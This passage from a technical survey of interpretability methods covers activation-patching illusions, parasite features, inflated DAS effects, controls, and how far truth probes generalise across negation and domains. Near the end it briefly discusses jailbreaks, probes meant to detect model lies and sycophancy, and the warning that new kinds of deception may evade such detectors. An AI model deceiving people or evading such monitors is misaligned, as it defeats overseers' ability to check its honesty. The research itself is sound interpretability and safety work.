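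The reply shows that an unread component isn't enough to discredit a direction. But the result for the whole MLP state still counts against the MLP direction as an account of how GPT-2 normally picks a name. Perhaps the MLP carries the signal twice, with opposite effects that cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because it would have to be true of a great many MLPs. Even if it were true, this MLP's net contribution would not help the model choose the right name.

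### Unnatural states

Partial patches can create unnatural states, like the toy activation (−2, 1) that neither film review produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard this is to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The only convex shape that avoids the problem is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because it is the only one in which every value of one number can occur with every value of the others.

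Grant and colleagues measure how much patched states differ from natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the least work, meaning amount times distance, needed to turn one set of activations into another. Two samples of natural activations also differ a little, so the distance between them serves as a baseline. The researchers tested three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. For all three, the distance between the resulting states and the natural ones was greater than the baseline.

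Such divergence can be harmless. A change v may have no effect on the output, meaning that f(h + v) = f(h) for every natural activation h, where f is the rest of the network's computation. Or the later layers may use only the sign of some number in the activation. Changing that number from 5 to 2 might create a combination of values that no input produces, but the output would stay the same.

Grant and colleagues call divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In their example, class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network answers "A" if the sum of three hidden units is positive. One of these units computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 for all four activations.

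To turn B into A, we add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The activation (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The normally silent unit rises to 0.5, the other two stay at 0, and the network outputs "A". So the patch succeeds entirely through a unit that no real example of A activates. If we move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of real A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the sum falls to 0 and the effect disappears. For the other B activation, the same patch works through a unit that some real A inputs do use. We therefore can't tell from the patch's success on both inputs that it works in two different ways.

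A hidden pathway can also change behaviour in untested situations. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, and a number that stands for the context. The network switches to C when this number exceeds a threshold, which the patch lowers from 1.25 to 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only with the number at 0 wouldn't notice the change.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues train DAS with an added penalty on the distance between each patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the values the patch is meant to produce. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In a synthetic task, they learned a map on one group of classes and tested it on another. Accuracy on the new classes tended to be lower when divergence was higher, and divergence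 accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

But Grant and colleagues say that staying close to natural states only lowers the risk of harmful divergence, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a patch along a single direction never moves an activation further than the distance between the two natural activations, yet it can still activate a hidden pathway.

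The most convincing edits to Othello-GPT produced boards that no game can reach, so an unnatural state is not always a defect in an experiment.

### Parasite features

Makelov and colleagues' illusion needs a direction that is normally dormant. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a similar problem that can arise from two directions in ordinary use. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, then add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The neuron doesn't change the model's output on any input, so gender can't control the verb, but a patch can make gender appear to control it.

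Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first encodes gender (−3 for "man" and 3 for "woman"), and the rest of the model doesn't use it. The second encodes whether the subject is singular (−1) or plural (1), and the model writes "are" when this second number is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1).

We now patch from "woman" into "man" along the 45-degree line, whose direction is (1, 1)/√2. The scores along this line are 2/√2 for "woman" and −4/√2 for "man", so they differ by 6/√2. The patch adds (3, 3) to "man", which is 6/√2 times the direction.

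| Patch from "woman" into "man" | Activation | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−3, −1) | is |
| Gender only | (3, −1) | is |
| Number only | (−3, −1) | is |
| The 45-degree direction | (0, 2) | are |
| The whole activation | (3, −1) | is |

The patch reads a difference in gender and writes part of it into grammatical number. In a real model, the gender direction might well have a use, such as choosing between "he" and "she", and the number direction would be used in every sentence. Sutter and colleagues call the combination a parasite feature because it links two directions that are unrelated in the model's own computation.

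The trick works here because the difference in gender is large. If the gender values were ±0.5, the patch would raise the second number only to −0.5, and the verb would stay singular. A rotation can't amplify the difference, but a more general linear map can, by reading it along one direction and writing a multiple of it along another. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can produce a parasite feature whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

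They then looked for parasites in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, they trained this map on 400 pairs of sentences so that feminine subjects would produce plural verbs. On 50 new pairs, it had a strong effect across many layers, generally stronger than a rotation alone. But using only a rotation doesn't prevent the problem. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation did about as well as the more flexible map. In its best layer, it shifted the odds towards the intended verb by a factor of nearly 13.

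It is implausible that gender controls the number of a verb, so Sutter and colleagues also tested a more plausible hypothesis. A benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that a language model may have an internal variable for the carry in addition. In 27 + 64, for example, 7 and 4 make 11, so a person carries 1 to the tens. If the model has such a variable, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of such sums, but attempts to find the variable with rotations had failed.

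The more flexible map did find an apparent carry variable in layer 20. But the same method also appeared to find variables that the model surely doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each whole number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and every one of these false hypotheses reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%. High accuracy for a change of 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model has a carry variable in that layer.

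The researchers also moved activations to points all over the plane that each map found and recorded how the output changed. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones. For the two suspected parasites, the inputs were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. Removing the plane from Llama's activations lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. The plane therefore seems hardly necessary for addition, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

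The main weakness of this work is its requirement that the two directions be "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues define only informally. In English, a subject's gender clearly doesn't determine whether its verb is plural. But a carry and a change in the tens digit are connected, so it is harder to rule out that the model connects them too. The false hypotheses show that the map would have succeeded whether or not the model connects them. Sutter and colleagues say the model might still represent the carry in some other form.

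Running the model is enough to show that the claim about gender is false, because the model writes "is" after "the woman". Running it doesn't show whether the hypothesis about the carry is false, because any model that adds correctly gives the answers the hypothesis predicts.

### Inflated effects

Tigges and colleagues reported that patching their trained sentiment direction throughout a layer of Pythia-1.4b had 109.8% of the effect of patching the whole layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how patching part of a state can have more effect than patching all of it, and why DAS tends to find such parts.

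They measure the output as log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities. The total effect T is the change in log odds when one input replaces the other. Whole-state patching copies the entire activation. It gives exactly T at the last activation before the output, because the prediction depends only on that activation.

Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient, which lists how fast the log odds rise with each number in the activation. For a small change v, the effect on the output is roughly w · v. Now split Δ into parts at right angles to one another, Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. Since the parts add up to Δ,

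w · Δ = w · Δ₁ + w · Δ₂ + …

The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole, to first order (ignoring any change in the gradient as the activation moves). So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output in the opposite direction.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, Δ is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1). The direction with the largest effect is halfway between the two.

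| What we patch | Change in the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The halfway direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Everything else | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The two inputs have the same second number, but the patch along the halfway direction raises it, and patching everything else would lower it by the same amount. If w were (0, 1) instead, the example would have the form of Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathway. Patching the whole activation would then do nothing, but a patch along the new halfway direction would have an effect of 0.5.

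When all the pairs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the average change in the activation. At 45 degrees, this gives 1.207. In tasks where every pair contrasts the same two answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives about 3.3.

In the running example, Qwen2.5-0.5B completes the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". T is the effect of switching the entire input. Patching the whole state at the last activation has an effect of exactly T by definition, but the direction that DAS learned there had an effect of 3.0 T.

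DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability for the predicted answer. It keeps rewarding larger effects until the model is certain, so training moves effects towards the top of their possible range. To test this explanation, Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained DAS from the same starting points and changed only the objective, to the squared difference between each patch's effect and T.

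They did this for up to 90 tasks in each of fourteen models. With cross-entropy, the learned direction exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and the median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T across models. With squared error, the median distance from T was 3.0%. The network and the data were the same, so changing the objective removed most of the excess.

Inside the network, one token's activation usually carries only part of the total effect, and the gap between DAS and whole-state patching can be much larger. At the verb "cherished" in layer 10, whole-state patching had an effect of 0.09 T, while DAS had an effect of 0.86 T. Most of the difference came from attention. The DAS patch made the last token attend more to the verb, and when the researchers held all later attention fixed, 89% of DAS's effect disappeared.

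Across six small models, DAS produced a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. Using T as the target for the squared error didn't remove the excess, because most places don't normally produce an effect as large as T. Using the effect of whole-state patching at the same place as the target brought the learned effect close to that value.

CausalGym is a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects. The median score of distributed alignment search (DAS) on it is two to three times that of whole-state patching. DAS is the only method tested that consistently exceeds whole-state patching, but it is also the only one trained to produce a larger effect, so its lead isn't evidence that it has located the variable better. This lead may not show up in interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because once whole-state patching gets every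 pair right, a learned direction can't score any higher.

Whole-state patching might understate the variable's real effect, because the patch also carries other differences that could pull the other way. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on sentences whose subjects differed in both noun and number, such as "minister" and "senators". When they changed only the number, the median effect of DAS was still between 1.20 T and 2.14 T, depending on the model. Changing only the noun had no effect on average, so the noun difference can't explain the excess over T.

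However, an inflated effect doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%, and they had other good evidence for it. Some published excesses are also unreliable. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the sentiment experiment on Pythia-1.4b, they got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%.

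### Controls

Whole-state patching is the most useful reference because it involves no training. In the example of the man and the woman, it leaves the verb singular and so exposes the parasite. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring its effect at the same place as the learned patch, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and using the larger result. If the learned patch has a larger effect than this, researchers shouldn't count the excess as stronger evidence about the network. If whole-state patching has no effect at a place, an effect from a learned direction there doesn't show that the network uses that place.

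This comparison works best when the two inputs differ only in the variable under study. Patching the whole state from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 would also copy information about the other digits, so it can't test the carry alone. Patching from 20 + 61, which has the same tens digits but no carry, could change the answer from 91 to 81 as predicted, but it could do so whether or not the model has a separate variable for the carry. Whole-state patching can show that information passes through a location, but not how the network encodes it there.

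Comparing an intervention with random directions shows whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the effect. This is a weak control for a trained intervention, because a random direction hasn't been trained to produce the effect. A harder test is to run the same search on a layer or network with random weights. GPT-2's MLP direction fails this test, because Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction in a random MLP.

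Testing on held-out inputs rules out memorisation, and Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfits when its training data contain only a few names. But it doesn't rule out an intervention that works through a route the network doesn't normally use, because that route can work on new sentences as well as old ones. Sutter and colleagues trained a map that made the topic of a review, entertainment or food, control its sentiment. On held-out nouns and adjectives, the map still raised the probability of the intended verdict relative to the other 37-fold. In two of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, inflated effects also persisted on held-out prompts in nearly every case. In other tests, where the new sentences differed from the training ones in construction or template, the inflation often disappeared.

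To test the method itself, a researcher can train the same kind of map, in the same layer and with as much data, to find a variable that the network can't plausibly have. This serves the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's random labels for probes. If the false variable scores about as well as the proposed one, the scores are little evidence of which one the network uses. For a fair comparison, the false variable should be about as easy to fake as the proposed one. The carry that changes the answer by 3 comes close, because it has the same inputs and the same two states as the real carry and differs only in its effect on the answer.

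## Whether local interpretations add up to a global one

Even a patch that passes all of these controls is evidence only about inputs like those tested. The carry experiments used sums such as 27 + 64, but people who say that a model represents the carry usually mean that it does so in longer sums too. Claims that a model represents truth or an intention to cheat cover far more inputs than anyone could test.

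### Three meanings of "local"

Researchers use "local" and "global" for different contrasts. Sometimes "local" refers to a single input and "global" to the whole model. Suppose a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) has led a model to comply with a harmful request, and researchers find a change to the model's activations that would have made it refuse. As Joshi and colleagues point out, this finding supports a claim about that one run, and the same change might do nothing on other prompts. In discussions of holism, "local" refers to the meaning of one state and "global" to an interpretation of the whole system.

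For probes and monitors, the most important difference between a local and a global interpretation is whether it works on some kinds of input or on all kinds. A researcher may have one interpretation that works on statements about cities and another that works on arithmetic, but the two may not fit together into one account of what the network represents. Researchers have worked on this problem most with truth probes.

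### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to detect whether a statement a language model reads is true. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. It was highly accurate on the sixth, so it hadn't just memorised facts about the training topics.

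All the training statements were affirmative, like "The city of Paris is in France." When Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probe on statements containing "not", it failed. They concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere, according to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024).

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that how well a linear truth probe generalizes depends heavily on its training data. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics and on new types of statement, but one trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. They also intervened on a model's activations and made it treat false statements as true. Their results left open whether the model has one general direction for truth or a separate narrow one for each type of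 statement.

### Two directions

Bürger and colleagues answered that the model has two directions, which a probe trained on affirmative statements mixes together. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements on the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G always leads from false statements towards true ones. The second direction, t_P, does the same when the statements are affirmative but runs the opposite way when they contain a negation.

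Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1). Once μ is subtracted from every activation, the affirmative statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a probe trained on them learns the direction (1, 1).

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 1) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
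| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The probe separates the affirmative statements perfectly and gives both negated ones a score of 0. If the training data include negated statements, only t_G separates true from false for both kinds of statement, so the probe has to learn that direction.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from the general direction in LLaMA3-8B. It was 94% accurate on topics they had left out of training, about the same as logistic regression trained on both types of statement. It was 95% accurate on role-played lies, such as an estate agent's denial that a house has termites, compared with 79% for logistic regression, though this test had only 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies. Its accuracy was only 75% on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were also new to it, and this is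 weak for a direction that is supposed to be universal. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the threshold, because different types of statement need different thresholds.

### The same probe in different layers

Bürger and colleagues studied only the twelfth layer, where true and false statements were furthest apart. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes in every layer of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, so it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

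The formula for the two directions also explains this. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, a probe along t_G + t_P gives a true affirmative statement a score of |t_G|² + |t_P|² and a true negated one a score of |t_G|² − |t_P|². The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly when t_P is shorter than t_G, and backwards when t_P is longer. For example, if t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 2, the scores are 5 and −3.

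In layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. We would expect this ratio of roughly four to one if t_P is twice as long as t_G, since variance grows with the square of length. In layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, as in the example with equal lengths. In the middle layers, t_G dominated, and the probe trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal fact about how it represents truth.

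They say that the early probes mainly capture a surface feature, whether the sentence contains a negation, but a probe that read only the negation couldn't separate true affirmative statements from false ones. The product τp is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both statements about Australia. The early direction therefore seems to track whether the city and the country belong together, ignoring "not". This description fits affirmative and negated statements equally well, whereas "truth" fits only affirmative statements, where the two properties coincide.

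### How far truth directions reach

Poulis and colleagues tested truth probes on statements that take more steps to check than simple facts, such as a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on the same kind of statement about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, close to guessing, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. A linear probe could therefore find the information, but not along the direction that worked for two cities. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. Harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

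The wording around a statement also affects what a probe learns. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes for simple facts learned directions nearly at right angles to those learned without the question. Yet transfer sometimes improved. Probes trained on sums with two operations had worked poorly on facts about cities, but they reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt included a question of this kind. Perhaps the question leads the model to compute a more general judgement of correctness, which it doesn't compute when given the statement alone.

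Related studies use probes to detect whether a model's own answer is correct. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that such probes mostly fail on new tasks, although probes for three sets of factual questions worked on each other's questions. They concluded that there is no universal geometry of truth. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, got a more encouraging result on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on its own questions.

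The failures of transfer are better evidence against a shared direction than the right angles are. Suppose two probes have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If the first number in the activation varies a lot and the second hardly at all, both probes depend almost entirely on the first number, and they will agree on nearly every input. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the comparison by how much the activations vary:

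cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. If the two numbers are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.01, the ordinary cosine is 0 and the corrected one is 0.98. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the corrected measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

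### A spectrum of truth directions

Ying and colleagues think the conflicting results are compatible because a model has truth directions at every level of generality. They tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two further datasets.

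One of the two was about sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again after a user had claimed expertise and suggested an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But a model might switch because it now believes the expert. A perfect truth probe would then score changed and unchanged answers alike, and its AUROC would be 0.5. We therefore can't tell from the low score whether the probe missed a lie or there was no lie to detect.

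In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they went against what the user had asked for. The AUROC would be near 0 for a probe that tracked literal truth and near 1 for one that tracked the user's expectations. The score of 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither very well.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on every one. They take this to confirm that the model has general truth directions that probes trained on a single dataset fail to find. But a joint probe can do well even if the domains share no truth direction. Suppose truth moves activations by (±1, 0) in one domain and by (0, ±1) in another. A probe trained on either domain scores every statement in the other 0, but a probe trained on both learns (1, 1), which scores every true statement 1 and every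 false one −1. A space with thousands of dimensions has room to combine many unrelated directions in this way.

A better test is to leave a domain out of the training data and then try the probe on it. If a third domain uses a third dimension, the combined probe gives every statement in it a score of 0. Transfer among the five kinds of truth passes this kind of test, so those kinds probably share something. The joint probe's success on sycophancy doesn't count as passing, because its training data included sycophancy. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

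They also suggest that the general direction might be only a combination of narrow ones, because it worked less well for steering. On 1,024 factual questions, steering Llama-8B along the narrow directions multiplied the odds of the right answer against a wrong one by about 1.05 on average, compared with about 0.93 for the general direction. These effects are small, and factual questions favour directions learned from facts. Still, the results don't support the idea that the model uses the general direction when it answers.

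### When local accounts can be joined

A general theory would help researchers predict when accounts of different input regions will combine. Wang (2026) sketches one in the seminar slides *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability*. In this theory, an account must pass much the same matching test as an algorithm does in causal abstraction. Wang divides the inputs into overlapping regions and asks whether accounts that agree on the overlaps always combine into one account covering all the inputs.

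Exact agreement is too much to ask of real probes, so Wang allows each account a small error. This creates a problem that no comparison of two regions can reveal. Suppose a simplified account treats three inputs, one from each of three regions, as the same, so it has to predict a single output for all of them. The system's real outputs are pairs of numbers that form a triangle with sides of length 2:

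(0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1.73)

The account is allowed an error of up to 1.1. The point halfway between any two of the outputs is 1 away from each, so one prediction is accurate enough for both. For all three, the best prediction is the centre of the triangle, (1, 0.58), which is about 1.15 from each corner. Any two of the regions can therefore share an account, but all three cannot.

This can't happen when the output is a single number. If no two outputs are more than 2.2 apart, the midpoint between the lowest and the highest is within 1.1 of them all. Wang generalises the point with Helly's theorem, a 1923 result about overlapping convex sets. For an output of k numbers, checking every group of k + 1 regions is enough, provided the account has no memory. For probabilities over k classes, groups of k are enough. A language model assigns probabilities to many thousands of possible next tokens,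 so the theorem requires checking groups far larger than pairs.

Memory causes a different problem. In Wang's other example, a classifier reads a review as a series of positive and negative words and keeps a score from 0 to 3. Each positive word raises the score by one and each negative word lowers it by one, within those limits. The classifier calls the review "negative" if the score is 0 or 1 and "positive" if it is 2 or 3. Wang splits this system into two overlapping regions, but the point is easier to check with three.

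| Scores that occur in the region | A simple account that fits exactly |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The verdict is always "negative" |
| 1 and 2 | The verdict follows the latest word |
| 2 and 3 | The verdict is always "positive" |

The local accounts agree wherever they overlap, since the verdict is "negative" at 1 and "positive" at 2 in every region. But no account of the whole system can be as simple as they are. One more negative word changes a "positive" verdict if the score was 2 but not if it was 3, so a global account has to distinguish 2 from 3. For the same reason, it has to distinguish 0 from 1. A global account exists, but it needs four states, as many as the classifier itself.

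These are theoretical results about invented systems. Wang lists as an open question how often such failures occur in real models.

### Mismatched maps inside a language model

Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, measures a related problem in a real model, Llama 3.2 3B. Many researchers assume that one dictionary of features can describe a layer in every context. Javidnia instead treats a layer like an atlas, with a separate map for each region. He took about 200,000 activations from prose, web text and code, sorted them into 128 clusters of similar activations, and gave each cluster its own set of 32 coordinates. Three things can then go wrong:

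- Jamming occurs when a cluster has more active features than the model can keep apart, given the directions that affect its predictions. In 34 to 36 of the 40 clusters examined, depending on the settings, Javidnia could prove that some interference between features was unavoidable.
- Shearing is a mismatch between neighbouring maps. Javidnia learned a translation between each pair of neighbours from activations near their border and compared it with a fixed reference translation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average mismatch was 0.20 and the largest was 0.37.
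- Holonomy is the mismatch that accumulates around a closed loop of clusters. If mismatches arose only from the way each cluster's coordinates happened to be chosen, they would cancel by the end of the loop. The average was 0.55, which is what we would get if every direction came back turned by about 46 degrees.

Some of the holonomy comes from poor estimates. When Javidnia kept only the more reliable translations, the average holonomy fell to 0.46, but the number of loops fell from 84 to 17.

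Wang and Javidnia ask different questions. Wang's accounts predict what a system will do, while Javidnia's maps are coordinate systems that nobody has interpreted. Javidnia also notes that the mismatches are relative to the reference translation he chose, not to an absolute standard of meaning. Every translation in the atlas could preserve a truth direction while scrambling most other directions. The measurements are a good reason not to assume that a dictionary learned on prose will work on code, but they can't show that any particular interpretation fails to carry over.

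### Finding where an interpretation holds

When an interpretation works on only some inputs, its average score doesn't show which ones. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs on which a proposed match between a network and an algorithm holds. They patch between two inputs in both directions and link the inputs if both outputs match the algorithm's predictions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

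The simplest case is a version of GPT-2 trained to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between two symbols. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found an early state that seemed to represent the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. The method sorted the inputs into two groups. In one, A and B were never both true, so the answer was the same as C. The state evidently represented C, so on those inputs it seemed to represent the answer. In the other group, A and B were both true, so the answer was always "true".

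We can join the two local accounts by adding a variable for whether A and B are both true, which determines which account applies. Li, Tan and colleagues found a state for that variable too. By repeating the procedure, they recovered the whole formula, and the evidence favoured it over a logically equivalent one, "(A or C) and (B or C)". Similarly, we can combine the truth directions in layer 12 into one account once we know whether a statement is negated.

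In the second case, the language model Gemma-2-2B is given ten short descriptions like "John fills a cup with beer" and then outputs who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs were linked, but the hypothesis worked well when the question was about one of the first three descriptions or the last. A classifier trained on the model's internal features could identify new inputs on which the hypothesis held, and patches among those inputs had an IIA of 98%.

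High accuracy within a group is also nearly meaningless if the variable has the same value throughout the group. The third case used DAS to look for a state in Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language people speak in a city. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. If we patch the language from one English-speaking city into another, the right output is still "English", so a patch that did nothing would be scored as correct.

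### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that a local interpretation can be useful beyond its region. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they tested whether variables found on familiar inputs could predict when a model would be right on unfamiliar ones. Their five tasks ranged from working out which of two people received a gift to answering exam questions. For each task, they used or found an account of how the model gets familiar cases right, then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency of a price or the language that people's names come from. The model's accuracy fell, so there were both right and wrong answers to predict.

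Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works like this for a question about whether a price lies between two limits:

1. Run the model on a new question, with prices in Turkish lira, and record its answer and the state that carries the relevant variable.
2. Patch that state into runs on familiar questions in dollars, which the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Average the probability that the patched runs give the answer from the lira question.

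A high average means the state has its usual effect, so the model probably reached its new answer in the familiar way. The method can be used without the correct answer to the new question. A second method, value probing, measures how clearly the state falls on one side of the boundary between the variable's possible values.

Huang and colleagues compared these causal methods with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to predict correctness from activations chosen without regard to their causal role. On familiar inputs, the causal methods were about as good as confidence or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, they clearly outperformed the alternatives, and counterfactual simulation improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

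This is a good reason to prefer variables that researchers have tested with interventions, at least for predicting errors. The method is useful because the original account fails on some inputs and we can detect which. It can still miss some errors. For example, if the model misreads a price in lira and then makes the comparison in the usual way, the state will have its usual effect even though the answer is wrong.

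### What a local interpretation licenses

A local interpretation supports predictions and interventions for new inputs similar to those researchers tested it on. Joshi and colleagues give the example of changing some activations and finding that a model refuses more often on a set of prompts. This shows that the change has that effect under the tested conditions, but it doesn't yet show that we have found the model's mechanism for refusing or that the change will work against a new jailbreak.

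A local interpretation is enough for many purposes if we can tell when an input falls outside the tested region. Someone using the position hypothesis for Gemma could run the classifier first and apply the hypothesis only where it is likely to hold. For a truth probe, the interpretation naturally covers less than a whole model, so an accurate label might be "separates true from false affirmative statements about cities in layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B". This label is clumsy, but users would have known from it not to rely on the probe for sentences containing "not".

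We should be equally careful about concluding from a probe's failure to transfer that a network has no general representation. The network may still have a shared direction that the training data didn't single out, as with affirmative and negated statements in layer 12. A shared direction may also appear in a later layer, or only when the prompt asks for a judgement.

The failure may also mean that we described the state wrongly. If the child in the same-or-different example fails with arrows, Geiger, Harding and Icard would limit the content of the child's state to a narrower domain. That makes sense if the child does no better than chance with arrows. But it would be wrong for the early truth probes, which consistently classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. "The city is in the country" describes what the probes detected in both affirmative and negated statements,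 so the domain doesn't need to be narrowed.

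## How to choose between rival descriptions of the same state

Researchers could distinguish "true" from "the city is in the country" only by using negated statements. The same problem arises whenever two properties always occur together in a probe's data. If every favourable review contains words of praise and no hostile review does, a probe for praise and a probe for favourable verdicts have identical labels, so they end up with the same weights and accuracy. Researchers have to think of the rival property before they can find inputs on which the two differ.

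Friedman and Duede list some properties that could be mistaken for truth in a typical dataset: being reasonable, being common knowledge, and being widely believed by experts. They worry that researchers test for the concepts that come naturally to people and miss the ones a network uses, and they give the board in Othello as one example.

### Black or white, mine or yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* showed that linear probes could read the board once the discs were labelled "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

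A little algebra explains the difference. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc belongs to the player about to move if

m = c × t

equals 1. If the network encodes m along a direction, a linear probe can read it there. Recovering the colour takes a further step, multiplying m by t, which a linear probe can't do but a small neural network can. On positions where it is always black's turn, m and c are equal, and nobody could tell the two linear probes apart.

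The linear reading shows that later layers could get "mine" or "yours" in a single step. This is good evidence about the information's format but weaker evidence about its content, because a network could use a state that only a more complicated probe can read. The same researchers controlled the network's moves by adding and subtracting these directions, which suggests that later layers use the board state in this format.

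The network's ability to find legal moves is a better argument for "mine" than simplicity is. Suppose a black disc stays on C4 for ten moves. Its score along the "mine" direction changes sign at every move. If a positive score means "mine", the represented state is right in all ten positions. If it meant "black", the state would be wrong in five of them, and it would be hard to explain how the network kept finding legal moves.

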